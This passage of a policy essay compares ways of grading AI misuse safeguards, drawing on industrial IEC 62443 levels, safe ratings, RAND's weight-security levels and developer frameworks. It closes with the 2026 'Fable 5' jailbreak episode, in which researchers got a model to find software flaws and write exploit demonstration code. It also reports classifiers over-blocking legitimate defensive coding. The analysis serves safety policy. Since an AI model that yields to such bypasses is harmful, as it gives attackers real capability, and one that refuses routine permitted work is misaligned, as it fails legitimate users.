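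Ratings for safes are simpler. The American testing company UL has staff try to break into a safe with a specified set of tools. For the TL-15 rating, the door must hold out for 15 minutes against common hand tools and portable power tools. TL-30 requires 30 minutes and allows additional tools, including power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe. A jeweller whose alarm brings the police within 20 minutes can use these ratings directly, because a TL-30 safe should hold until they arrive and a TL-15 safe might not.

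Davies's times for AI safeguards, ten minutes and seven hours, are measurements of this second kind, though without an agreed set of tools. Under both the test for safes and the Common Criteria, a product gets a better rating than it deserves if the testers miss an easy way in.

### Why a level has no probability attached

The definitions of SL 1 to SL 4 don't specify how often an attack will happen or how likely it is to succeed. Under Part 3-2, owners should still consider the likelihood of threats when they choose a target. In practice, they often pick a word such as "unlikely" or "possible" from a ranked list. Braband notes that ISO 27005, a general standard on information security risk, deliberately uses "likelihood" instead of "probability", and that, according to the standard, the result depends on a subjective choice of scale.

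He gives two reasons why probabilities from safety engineering don't apply to security. Past experience is a poor guide, because the risk can change at once when someone discovers a new vulnerability. Attacks, or at least targeted ones, also aren't random, because people choose to make them and exploit flaws that were in the design from the start. In practice, a safety authority also has to approve a railway's risk assessment, and it will find subjective probabilities hard to accept when lives depend on them.

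*The Notion of Security Risk* adds that in security, unlike in safety, the chances of harm depend on who knows about a flaw. A vulnerability in a controller might go unnoticed for ten years, then become dangerous everywhere the controller is used on the day somebody publishes it, even though the controllers haven't changed.

This argument is strongest for targeted attacks, which are the main concern of SL 3 and SL 4. It is weaker for malware that spreads to any machine it can reach, because a company with good records could estimate how often it encounters such malware.

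### The formula that failed its vote

The committee did once try to calculate security levels in the style of a SIL. In the earlier example of the gas vessel, the shut-off valve had to reduce the rate of explosions by a factor of 400, and that factor determined the SIL. A draft of part 3-2 from August 2015 proposed something similar for attacks. The user would rate likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and then calculate:

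risk = likelihood × impact

risk reduction factor = risk ÷ 4

target level = risk reduction factor − ¼, rounded down, with a maximum of 4

An attack that is likely (4) and would have a moderate impact (3) has a risk of 12. Dividing by 4 gives 3, subtracting 0.25 gives 2.75, and rounding down gives SL 2.

Braband objects to almost every step. The draft treats a risk of 4 as tolerable without saying why. The ratings are only ranks, so an impact of 3 could be one and a half times as bad as an impact of 2, or fifty times as bad. Multiplying them, he argues, makes no more sense than multiplying the letters B and C. He shows that in similar schemes from safety engineering, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. Some of the same criticism applies to the Common Criteria, which also do arithmetic on ranked categories, but their evaluators at least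 have a specific attack to score.

The formula also gives only one number, but the standard requires seven. Using the same number for all seven would often set requirements far too high, since most control systems need less confidentiality than integrity. A low score leads to SL 0, which Braband thinks makes no sense for a safety-related system because such a system always needs protection against human error.

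For a scale based on attackers, the most important objection is that the formula changes what a level means. Elsewhere in the standard, SL 4 means protection against a highly motivated attacker with extended resources, but under the formula it means that a large risk needs reducing. An attack that is likely and has a critical impact scores 20 and leads to SL 4, even if the only people likely to try it have few resources and little motivation. Braband called the method dangerous because it lets users skip thinking about security and offers "pseudo-quantification pretending unjustified accuracy".

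The draft failed its vote, and the committee started again. The 2020 version of part 3-2 opens with the remark that "there is no simple recipe" for securing a control system. It leaves risk matrices to an annex that ISA labels informative, meaning it is guidance, not a requirement. CENELEC's 2026 draft brings risk reduction back into the definition of a security level, this time without a formula. It doesn't specify how much reduction corresponds to which attacker, so that part of Braband's objection still applies.

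### Scoring the attacker instead

A German railway guideline from 2015, DKE 0831-104, keeps the calculation to a minimum and applies it to the attacker. Braband describes the procedure. The railway operator and the safety authority first decide whether a zone faces malicious attack at all. If it doesn't, it gets SL 1. If it does, they consider each realistic type of attacker and look up a preliminary level:

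| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| System-specific know-how | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended know-how | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

Extended resources always lead to SL 4, on the reasoning that a rich attacker can buy the skills it lacks. The highest level for any attacker type counts. That level then drops by one if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do little harm to safety. The drop is still only one level if all three apply. Motivation is not scored separately, because it depends on where the attack takes place and how easily investigators could trace it. A team with medium resources and system-specific know-how therefore calls for SL 3 if it can attack from home, and SL 2 if it has to stand beside the track.

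The instruction to consider realistic attackers matters more than the table. The operator is supposed to start with who might realistically attack the system, rather than work out what a break-in would take and assume an attacker who could do it. This still requires judgement, but about people, so an intelligence service or a police force can help.

Braband acknowledges the criticism that this method focuses too much on the attacker's capability and neglects other aspects of security, including some of the consequences. He proposes using a risk matrix as a check, without multiplying anything. In his example, an analyst starts with level 1 for all seven requirements, then goes through the attack scenarios one by one. In one scenario, the analyst finds weak logins and user rights and raises the first two numbers to 2. In another, the analyst finds a problem with integrity and raises the third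 number to 2, or to 3 if 2 is not enough. If it goes to 3, the vector becomes (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The analyst then reassesses all the scenarios, because each change can affect the others.

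## The case for grading AI safeguards by attacker

The German railway guideline requires an operator to decide who might attack a zone before looking up a security level. The argument for treating AI misuse the same way rests on two facts that few people in the field dispute. People who misuse a model usually do it on purpose, and no safeguard stops everyone. An unqualified claim that a capable public model is safe from misuse is therefore almost certainly false, and an accurate claim has to specify which attackers the safeguards stop.

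Two safeguards can have the same failure rate but be vulnerable to very different attackers. Suppose two companies each have a safeguard that lets through one harmful request in 1,000. The first fails at random, so anybody who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The second never fails for amateurs but always fails for one professional team, which sends one in every 1,000 harmful requests.

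A claim that names an attacker is also easier to refute fairly. If a developer claims that its safeguards hold for a week against one person with no special training, a student who gets through in an afternoon disproves the claim, but a team of professionals that needs six months does not. In the dispute over the Claude Fable 5 bypass, such a claim would have made it relevant who found the bypass and with what help.

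Specifying which attackers a safeguard must stop also gives a developer a defensible reason to accept an imperfect one. Malicious amateurs with a few days to spend are presumably far more common than funded teams of specialists, and the specialists have less need of a chatbot. A safeguard that stops only the amateurs could therefore remove much of the danger. This part of the case is weaker because it relies on guesses about how many people would try, and it fails if one capable person shares a working jailbreak with the rest.

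### RAND's levels for stolen models

The nearest precedent in AI concerns the theft of model weights, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and sets out five levels of protection against such theft. It cites IEC 62443 as a standard that covers one kind of system and favours concrete requirements over flexibility, and places its own scheme nearer to that approach. Both RAND and the IEC abbreviate their levels to SL, but RAND's five are separate from the IEC's four.

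Each RAND level corresponds to a class of attacker, or "operational capacity" (OC). Unlike the IEC, RAND gives figures, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*:

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
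| OC3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for OC3 describe an outside group. An insider has far less money and expertise but already has access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same.

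A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" attackers in OC3. The other levels follow the same pattern, except that RAND words the top one more cautiously, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND does not think anyone can currently build an SL5 system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

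To decide which countermeasures belong at each security level, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed the countermeasures for each attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the measures against it would first appear at SL3. Eight of the 38 attacks were likely infeasible for the three weakest classes, so a company that defends only against criminals doesn't need to guard against those eight. RAND then adjusted the lists of countermeasures in further rounds with the experts.

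These scores connect measures to attackers more openly than IEC 62443 does, since a reader who disagrees with a score can see what would change. But they still rest on expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Grading by attacker also still depends on a success rate, because each score roughly estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

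Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. They suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, much as a plant owner sets a different target for each zone. Their experts judged several kinds of attack feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake, and an expensive defence with one such mistake may not stop even an OC1 attacker.

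RAND's levels cover only theft. Its report excludes misuse through the interfaces that paying customers use, so a model could meet SL4 and still be vulnerable to a published jailbreak.

### Whom developers promise to stop

Google uses RAND's security levels for protecting model weights but has no similar levels for safeguards against jailbreaks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each capability threshold. For models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends "2+", meaning RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. For a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels and leaves the specific measures open, as RAND advises.

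For misuse safeguards, which Google calls deployment mitigations, the framework has a process instead of levels. Staff build safeguards, test them, estimate the remaining risk and submit the result for internal approval. Google explains that these mitigations are more iterative and depend more on the capability in question. Evidence in a model's favour could include a refusal rate and jailbreak robustness that make threat actors unlikely to get through, but Google doesn't divide those actors into grades.

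The contrast is sharper in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). For the security of its systems, xAI promises to maintain a written goal that names the attackers it protects against, including sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored actors. For jailbreaks, it promises to keep evaluating and improving robustness, but does not say which attackers its safeguards must withstand. Yet xAI distinguishes between attackers when it describes the danger, expecting AI to lower the barriers for less sophisticated hackers and speed up the work of well-resourced ones.

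OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is vaguer on both counts. OpenAI commits to showing that its safeguards are "sufficient" but doesn't say which attackers they must stop. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI for also not specifying which actors its weight security stops. The framework may soon change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

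Anthropic comes closest to naming an attacker for jailbreaks, but only in its recommendations for all developers, which the April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists separately from the company's own plans. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could help expert-backed teams make new and worse weapons, it recommends that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

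The measures in Anthropic's own plan for known weapons include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to people who report jailbreaks. Comparing a safeguard with an earlier product shows whether protection has weakened, but not which attackers the safeguard stops. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for the known-weapons threshold continuously, but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". It revised the threshold for new weapons in May and issued another version of the policy in July.

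Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic used to commit to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Defending against powerful attackers is expensive, and a company that promises to do so when its competitors don't may fall behind them.

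Naming the attacker at least lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its security promise. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about its security standard for a class of more dangerous models. The original footnote excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the amended one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Outsiders could not have seen that change if Anthropic had promised only "appropriate security". They can also judge whether a promise is believable. When xAI claimed that its security was enough to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", the same commentary that criticised OpenAI called this very implausible and noted that xAI gave no justification.

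Companies name the thieves they defend against more readily than the jailbreakers, probably in part because security specialists have decades of cases showing what criminals and intelligence services can do to a company network. Another difference is that, apart from insiders, RAND's three weaker classes start with no access to the organisation, whereas anyone with an account can send requests to a public model and watch how it responds. There is also no accepted list of measures for stopping a given kind of jailbreaker. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) catalogues the available safeguards by function but does not recommend a combination, because measuring how well they resist new attacks is still "an active research area".

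### Proposals for misuse safeguards

GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, has gone furthest towards a scale for jailbreaks and other misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes assessing each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The assessment would cover the whole stack of safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release, which current evaluations mostly ignore. Results on the separate dimensions could then be combined into "safeguard levels" that would help people judge whether the safeguards are adequate against different threat actors.

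Several of GovAI's seven recommendations would supply evidence for such a level. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks separately for each category of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs after a bypass, and how they reassess the safeguards when new findings appear. The performance of a bypassed model is especially useful to know because some jailbreaks might degrade the model's answers too much for them to be of much help.

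The levels are only a sketch, and combining the dimensions looks like the hard part. One company might have excellent classifiers but let anyone sign up, while another has mediocre classifiers but admits only biologists whose identity it has checked. The second company may well be safer against a stranger with no credentials, but the first is safer against a dishonest biologist. Giving a company a single level would hide this difference, so an evaluator would have to give it a separate level for each kind of attacker.

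The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 already has levels, four for misuse safeguards and four for security. As the company summarises them in G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, the misuse levels rise with the danger the model poses:

| Deployment mitigation level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour |
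| 3 | Advanced safeguards, including red-teaming, phased release and adversarial testing |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models |

These descriptions grade models by the effort put into protecting them. An auditor could confirm that a level 2 model has a prompt filter, much as an IEC assessor confirms that a controller requires a second factor. Level 3 differs because it requires adversarial testing, which a model can undergo without passing. To make level 3 a claim about an attacker, G42 would have to specify who does the testing, for how long, and what result is good enough.

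The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards, but it doesn't grade them. UK AISI consulted developers and wants to standardise how they carry out these evaluations and present them to outsiders. It expects to update the material as safeguards change. A common format wouldn't establish how much protection is enough, but it would help with any of the scales, because an outsider can't check a claim about novices, or about one request in 1,000, without knowing what the developer tested.

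### Skill at the task and skill with the model

All these schemes need a description of the attacker, and IEC 62443 has a single column for the attacker's skills. That is a simplification even in a refinery, where breaking into a controller and knowing which valve to open take different knowledge. It becomes a serious problem with AI misuse, because the model can supply one of the skills. Someone who lacks the biology to make a weapon and hopes to get it from the model first has to get past its safeguards, which takes a largely unrelated skill.

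Capability thresholds describe the people a model would help, based on their skill at the harmful task. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it meaningfully helps "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A consensus threshold in an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum also concerns help to non-experts. A safeguard level would instead describe the people the safeguard stops.

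If a model can help novices in biology, its safeguards have to stop anyone who knows at least a little biology, including people who are very good at jailbreaking models. A novice in biology may be an experienced programmer who has jailbroken models for years, or may have a friend who has. A two-person team with one good biologist and one good jailbreaker has both skills.

Google relies on the gap between the two skills when it sets its security level for weights. It reasons that the people a model would help most with biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to match an OC3 group at stealing weights, so "2+" is enough. This reasoning makes sense for theft, where each thief has to carry out a break-in, but not for jailbreaks, because copying a jailbreak takes far less skill than finding one, as Davies's ten-minute result showed.

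Some evidence suggests that current safeguards do little to hinder novices. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and two universities, compared non-experts with AI help to non-experts with only internet search on biology tasks done at a computer. The group with AI consistently did better, and on several benchmarks outscored trained experts. Refusals seemed to make little difference. The study shows that people with little skill in biology can still get a model to help them, but not that any of them could have made a pathogen, which takes laboratory work.

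Anthropic's recommendations partly allow for the gap. The threshold for new weapons covers models that would help, for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the safeguards have to resist "well-resourced" teams. This leaves a margin of roughly one grade, but it is measured in resources and staff, not skill at jailbreaking.

The more capable the model, the less the attacker's own skill at the task matters. OpenAI says a model at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An attacker who gets such a model to cooperate hardly needs to know how to hack, so how dangerous a person is depends mostly on whether they can get past the model's safeguards.

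### Four levels for a biology assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that explains papers and helps plan experiments. It is open to the public, and university laboratories use it every day. The company wants to borrow the four levels of IEC 62443 for its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. A fairly literal translation might look like this:

| Level | Industrial wording | Biology assistant |
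|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | A student or researcher who strays into dangerous material without looking for it |
| SL 2 | Intentional, with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation | One person with an ordinary account and a free weekend, who tries jailbreaks that others have published |
| SL 3 | Intentional, with sophisticated means, moderate resources, system-specific skills and moderate motivation | A small team with several months, some money, and specialist skills |
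| SL 4 | As SL 3, but with extended resources and high motivation | A state programme with specialists of every kind and years to work |

SL 1 applies to AI safeguards almost unchanged. Nobody at this level is trying to defeat them, so their failure rate in ordinary use is suitable evidence of how well they work. Similarly, safety engineering covers most of SL 1 on the railways.

A published jailbreak is simple to use however much ingenuity went into it, so it counts as "simple means" at SL 2, and the SL 2 attacker becomes stronger whenever someone posts a better one. Industrial control systems have the same problem with published flaws. The company would have to date its claim about the assistant and test again as new jailbreaks appear. "Low motivation" also rules out less than it does in a plant. A person who has to climb a fence may give up after one attempt, but typing another message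 takes almost no effort unless the company notices and closes the account.

At SL 3, "system-specific skills" could mean skill in biology or skill with language models, and the two call for different defences. A practised jailbreaker with no training in biology will test the classifiers, but may not be able to tell whether the answers are right. A trained biologist may need no jailbreak for much of the work, because many of the questions will look like those the university laboratories ask every day. Stricter classifiers would stop more of those questions but also hinder the laboratories. Checking who the user is would help more. GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

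The company could write two numbers instead of one. Suppose its assistant gives substantial help to people with basic training in biology and very little to experts. The company might then set a target of level 3 for skill at jailbreaking, apply it to everyone with at least basic training, and take no special measures against experts whose questions look routine. If the next version could help experts make something new, the company would need new defences against them, though the target for skill at jailbreaking could stay the same, and a single "SL 3" would not show the change.

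The wording of SL 4 is easy to adapt to AI safeguards, but the company could hardly back up a claim to meet it. A state programme that can't get past the safeguards may try to steal the weights, and then the safeguards no longer matter. For this reason, Anthropic's recommendations treat jailbreaks and theft together, and for new biological weapons they suggest weight security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. If ordinary criminals could steal the company's weights, its claim to withstand jailbreak attempts by states would mean little. The company also has no list of measures to follow, since nobody has established which combination of safeguards would hold for years against specialists. For now, the company would be accurate to enter "not claimed" for SL 4, much as RAND states that SL5 is out of reach.

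After defining all four levels, the company would still have to decide which requests each one applies to. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that sorts biology into three domains of increasing risk and checks whether a model refuses the dangerous requests and answers the safe ones. The company could require level 3 for questions about weaponising a pathogen and level 1 for the least dangerous domain. It couldn't set the level for the middle domain from the descriptions of attackers alone, because that depends on how much damage the answers could do.

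## The case for grading by consequence

An attacker's skills and budget don't show how much damage a successful attack would do, so some industrial security engineers would base security levels on the potential damage instead. A plant owner who expects only amateur attackers may choose SL 2 for a tank whose contents could poison a town. If an amateur then uses a newly published exploit before the owner has fixed the flaw, the town is no better off than if an intelligence service had attacked the tank.

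### Levels based on the loss

According to PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a short guide for industrial companies, levels based on attackers make it hard to compare a cyberattack with the other risks a company pays to reduce. Many corporations therefore use their own definitions, based on consequences they can mostly put a price on. Their SL 1 covers a nuisance alarm, SL 2 slower production, SL 3 halted production or damaged equipment, and SL 4 a risk of death or the destruction of major equipment.

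Ginter (2026), in *How Much Is Enough?*, takes the objection further. He dislikes the usual formula of likelihood times impact because it gives a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare catastrophe (5 × 1 = 1 × 5), although nobody would protect a small shoe factory in the same way as the switches on a passenger railway. He also argues that likelihood is the wrong concept for the most sophisticated attacks, because repeating one on the same target almost always gives the same result. He recommends defending against any widely available capability, whoever has it now, because intent "can change in a heartbeat". This last argument counts against the IEC's use of motivation to define its levels.

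Ginter cites a matrix that Spanish law sets for railways. A high or very high impact leads to SL 4 even if the likelihood is very low. Likelihood affects the level only for smaller harms, and determines whether a moderate impact gets SL 2 or SL 3. Under the German guideline described earlier, a zone whose only realistic attackers have few resources and common know-how gets SL 2 at most, however many passengers are at risk. Ginter works for Waterfall Security, which sells the one-way network links he recommends for the most dangerous systems, but the Spanish rule doesn't depend on his product.

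*Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016), an article in ISA's own magazine, turns the idea into a procedure. Chemical plants already keep lists of possible accidents, with the causes and safeguards for each. For each accident, Marszal asks whether someone who had taken over the plant's computers could cause it and disable every safeguard. If even one safeguard works without a computer, as a relief valve does, he drops that accident from the analysis. Each remaining accident gets a security level based on its consequence and the company's tolerance for risk, and the zone takes the highest of these levels.

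Marszal's example is a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting it with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the beds. If a hacker shut off that hydrogen, the next bed would heat up, the heat would speed up the reaction, and the vessel and its pipes would eventually melt. The three safeguards are an automatic shut-off and two alarms that prompt an operator to act, and all of them rely on computers, so the hacker could disable them too. For the same hacker, Marszal's sample criteria call for SL 2 if the resulting fire could kill one person, and SL 4 if the leak could form a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the plant.

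Few plants could reach SL 4 without difficult and expensive changes, so Marszal suggests eliminating the scenario instead. He adds a second temperature sensor and connects it to an analogue relay that shuts a valve without software. A cyberattack can't disable the relay, so the scenario no longer needs a security level. A practical advantage of starting from consequences is that it leads engineers to ask whether they can make a break-in harmless, which may be cheaper than keeping a strong attacker out.

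Idaho National Lab, a US government laboratory, also starts from the worst event. It tells operators of critical infrastructure to accept that "if targeted by an advanced cyber adversary, they will be compromised". An electricity company might decide that it most needs to prevent a blackout of more than two days for a large share of its customers. It would then identify the devices that could cause one, work out how an adversary would reach them, and change the design. Dale Peterson (2021), an industrial security consultant, points out that assuming compromise puts the chance of a successful attack at 100 per cent whatever controls the owner installs. Taken literally, the assumption leaves no reason to prefer SL 4 to SL 1 against such an adversary.

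### The standard's reply

Defenders of IEC 62443 can answer that the risk assessment in part 3-2, the IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), already takes consequences into account. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) describes an initial assessment and a detailed one. In the initial assessment, the owner assumes that an attack succeeds and looks only at the consequences. If those are tolerable, the owner can skip the detailed assessment, though the alliance thinks this is unlikely for any system that could do serious harm. The detailed assessment adds likelihood, including whether anyone has the skills, resources and motivation to attack.

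The alliance includes the rival methods in this process, treating the Idaho laboratory's method as a source for the initial assessment. It places Marszal's method between the two stages because that method assigns levels rigorously but ignores likelihood. The alliance thinks a user could add likelihood fairly easily.

This reply deals with much of the objection. An owner who follows part 3-2 has to consider the poisoned town before choosing a target, and can choose SL 4 even if only amateurs seem interested. But it doesn't explain how to get from a given loss to a given attacker. The alliance's sample method assumes that each extra level reduces risk about tenfold, but the definitions of the levels don't include that figure. Braband had criticised the 2015 draft of part 3-2 for the same gap. Marszal's example has it too, because the number of people a toxic cloud would kill has little to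 do with the skill of whoever releases it, except that a more destructive target may attract more determined attackers.

### Capability thresholds

The objection is harder to answer for AI, where weak attackers can often get strong methods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Their skill with AI would be a poor measure of the harm they intend.

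Developers already consider consequences when they decide how dangerous a model is, since their capability thresholds mostly combine uplift with the severity of the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording for cyberattacks. Google's September 2025 framework set the threshold at enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's April 2025 framework rated a model "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, though an earlier version had described the danger without setting an exact threshold.

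Google's threshold depends on harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Google also makes a comparison with what attackers could do without generative AI, which is missing from OpenAI's wording. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" without reaching Google's threshold. This might happen if the model automates attacks that existing tools automate nearly as well.

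They propose expected harm as a common unit. For each type of attack, the core of the calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the difference between the expected harm with it and without it. Suppose small gangs make 1,000 extortion attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million. With a jailbroken model they make 2,000 attempts and 3 per cent succeed, which raises the expected harm to $60 million. Suppose also that two groups a year try to bring down a power grid, that a successful attack does $10 billion of damage, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. The expected harm from these attacks rises from $200 million to $600 million. In this invented example, the model adds $400 million of expected harm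 through the two grid attacks, ten times the $40 million it adds through extortion.

A developer that looked only at the number of harmful answers would see mostly extortion and could easily miss the larger danger. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act also focus on the largest harms, covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

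Real figures are much harder to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative and consider the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. The formula also includes the number of attempts and their chance of success, so using it still requires estimating who will attack and how well the safeguards will hold.

A threshold applies to the model's abilities, which determine how bad a failure of its safeguards could be. The threshold doesn't establish how serious a specific failure is once someone finds it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one such failure was.

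### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less heavily safeguarded version, to trusted partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme for the government to see powerful models before their release. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and met no objection.

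On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a way its researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Early that evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

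According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

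The government described the bypass as far more serious. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

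In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave the fullest defence of the order on the record. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that no review by other departments had been necessary. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

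Both sides argued from consequences. Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained, which weaker models could also provide, while officials seem to have looked at what else the underlying model could do if the bypass went further. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had reached. A chemical plant's hazard study lists what a hacker could do after taking over the computers. Fable 5 had no such list, so when a bypass exposed minor flaws, it was unclear whether the same technique would also expose major ones.

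The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, with no mention of any change for Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds. In a letter to Anthropic seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, and he reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again.

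Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Many security practitioners had already complained that the existing classifiers got in the way of legitimate defensive work, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the new classifier does little to hinder attackers while inconveniencing programmers.

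### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

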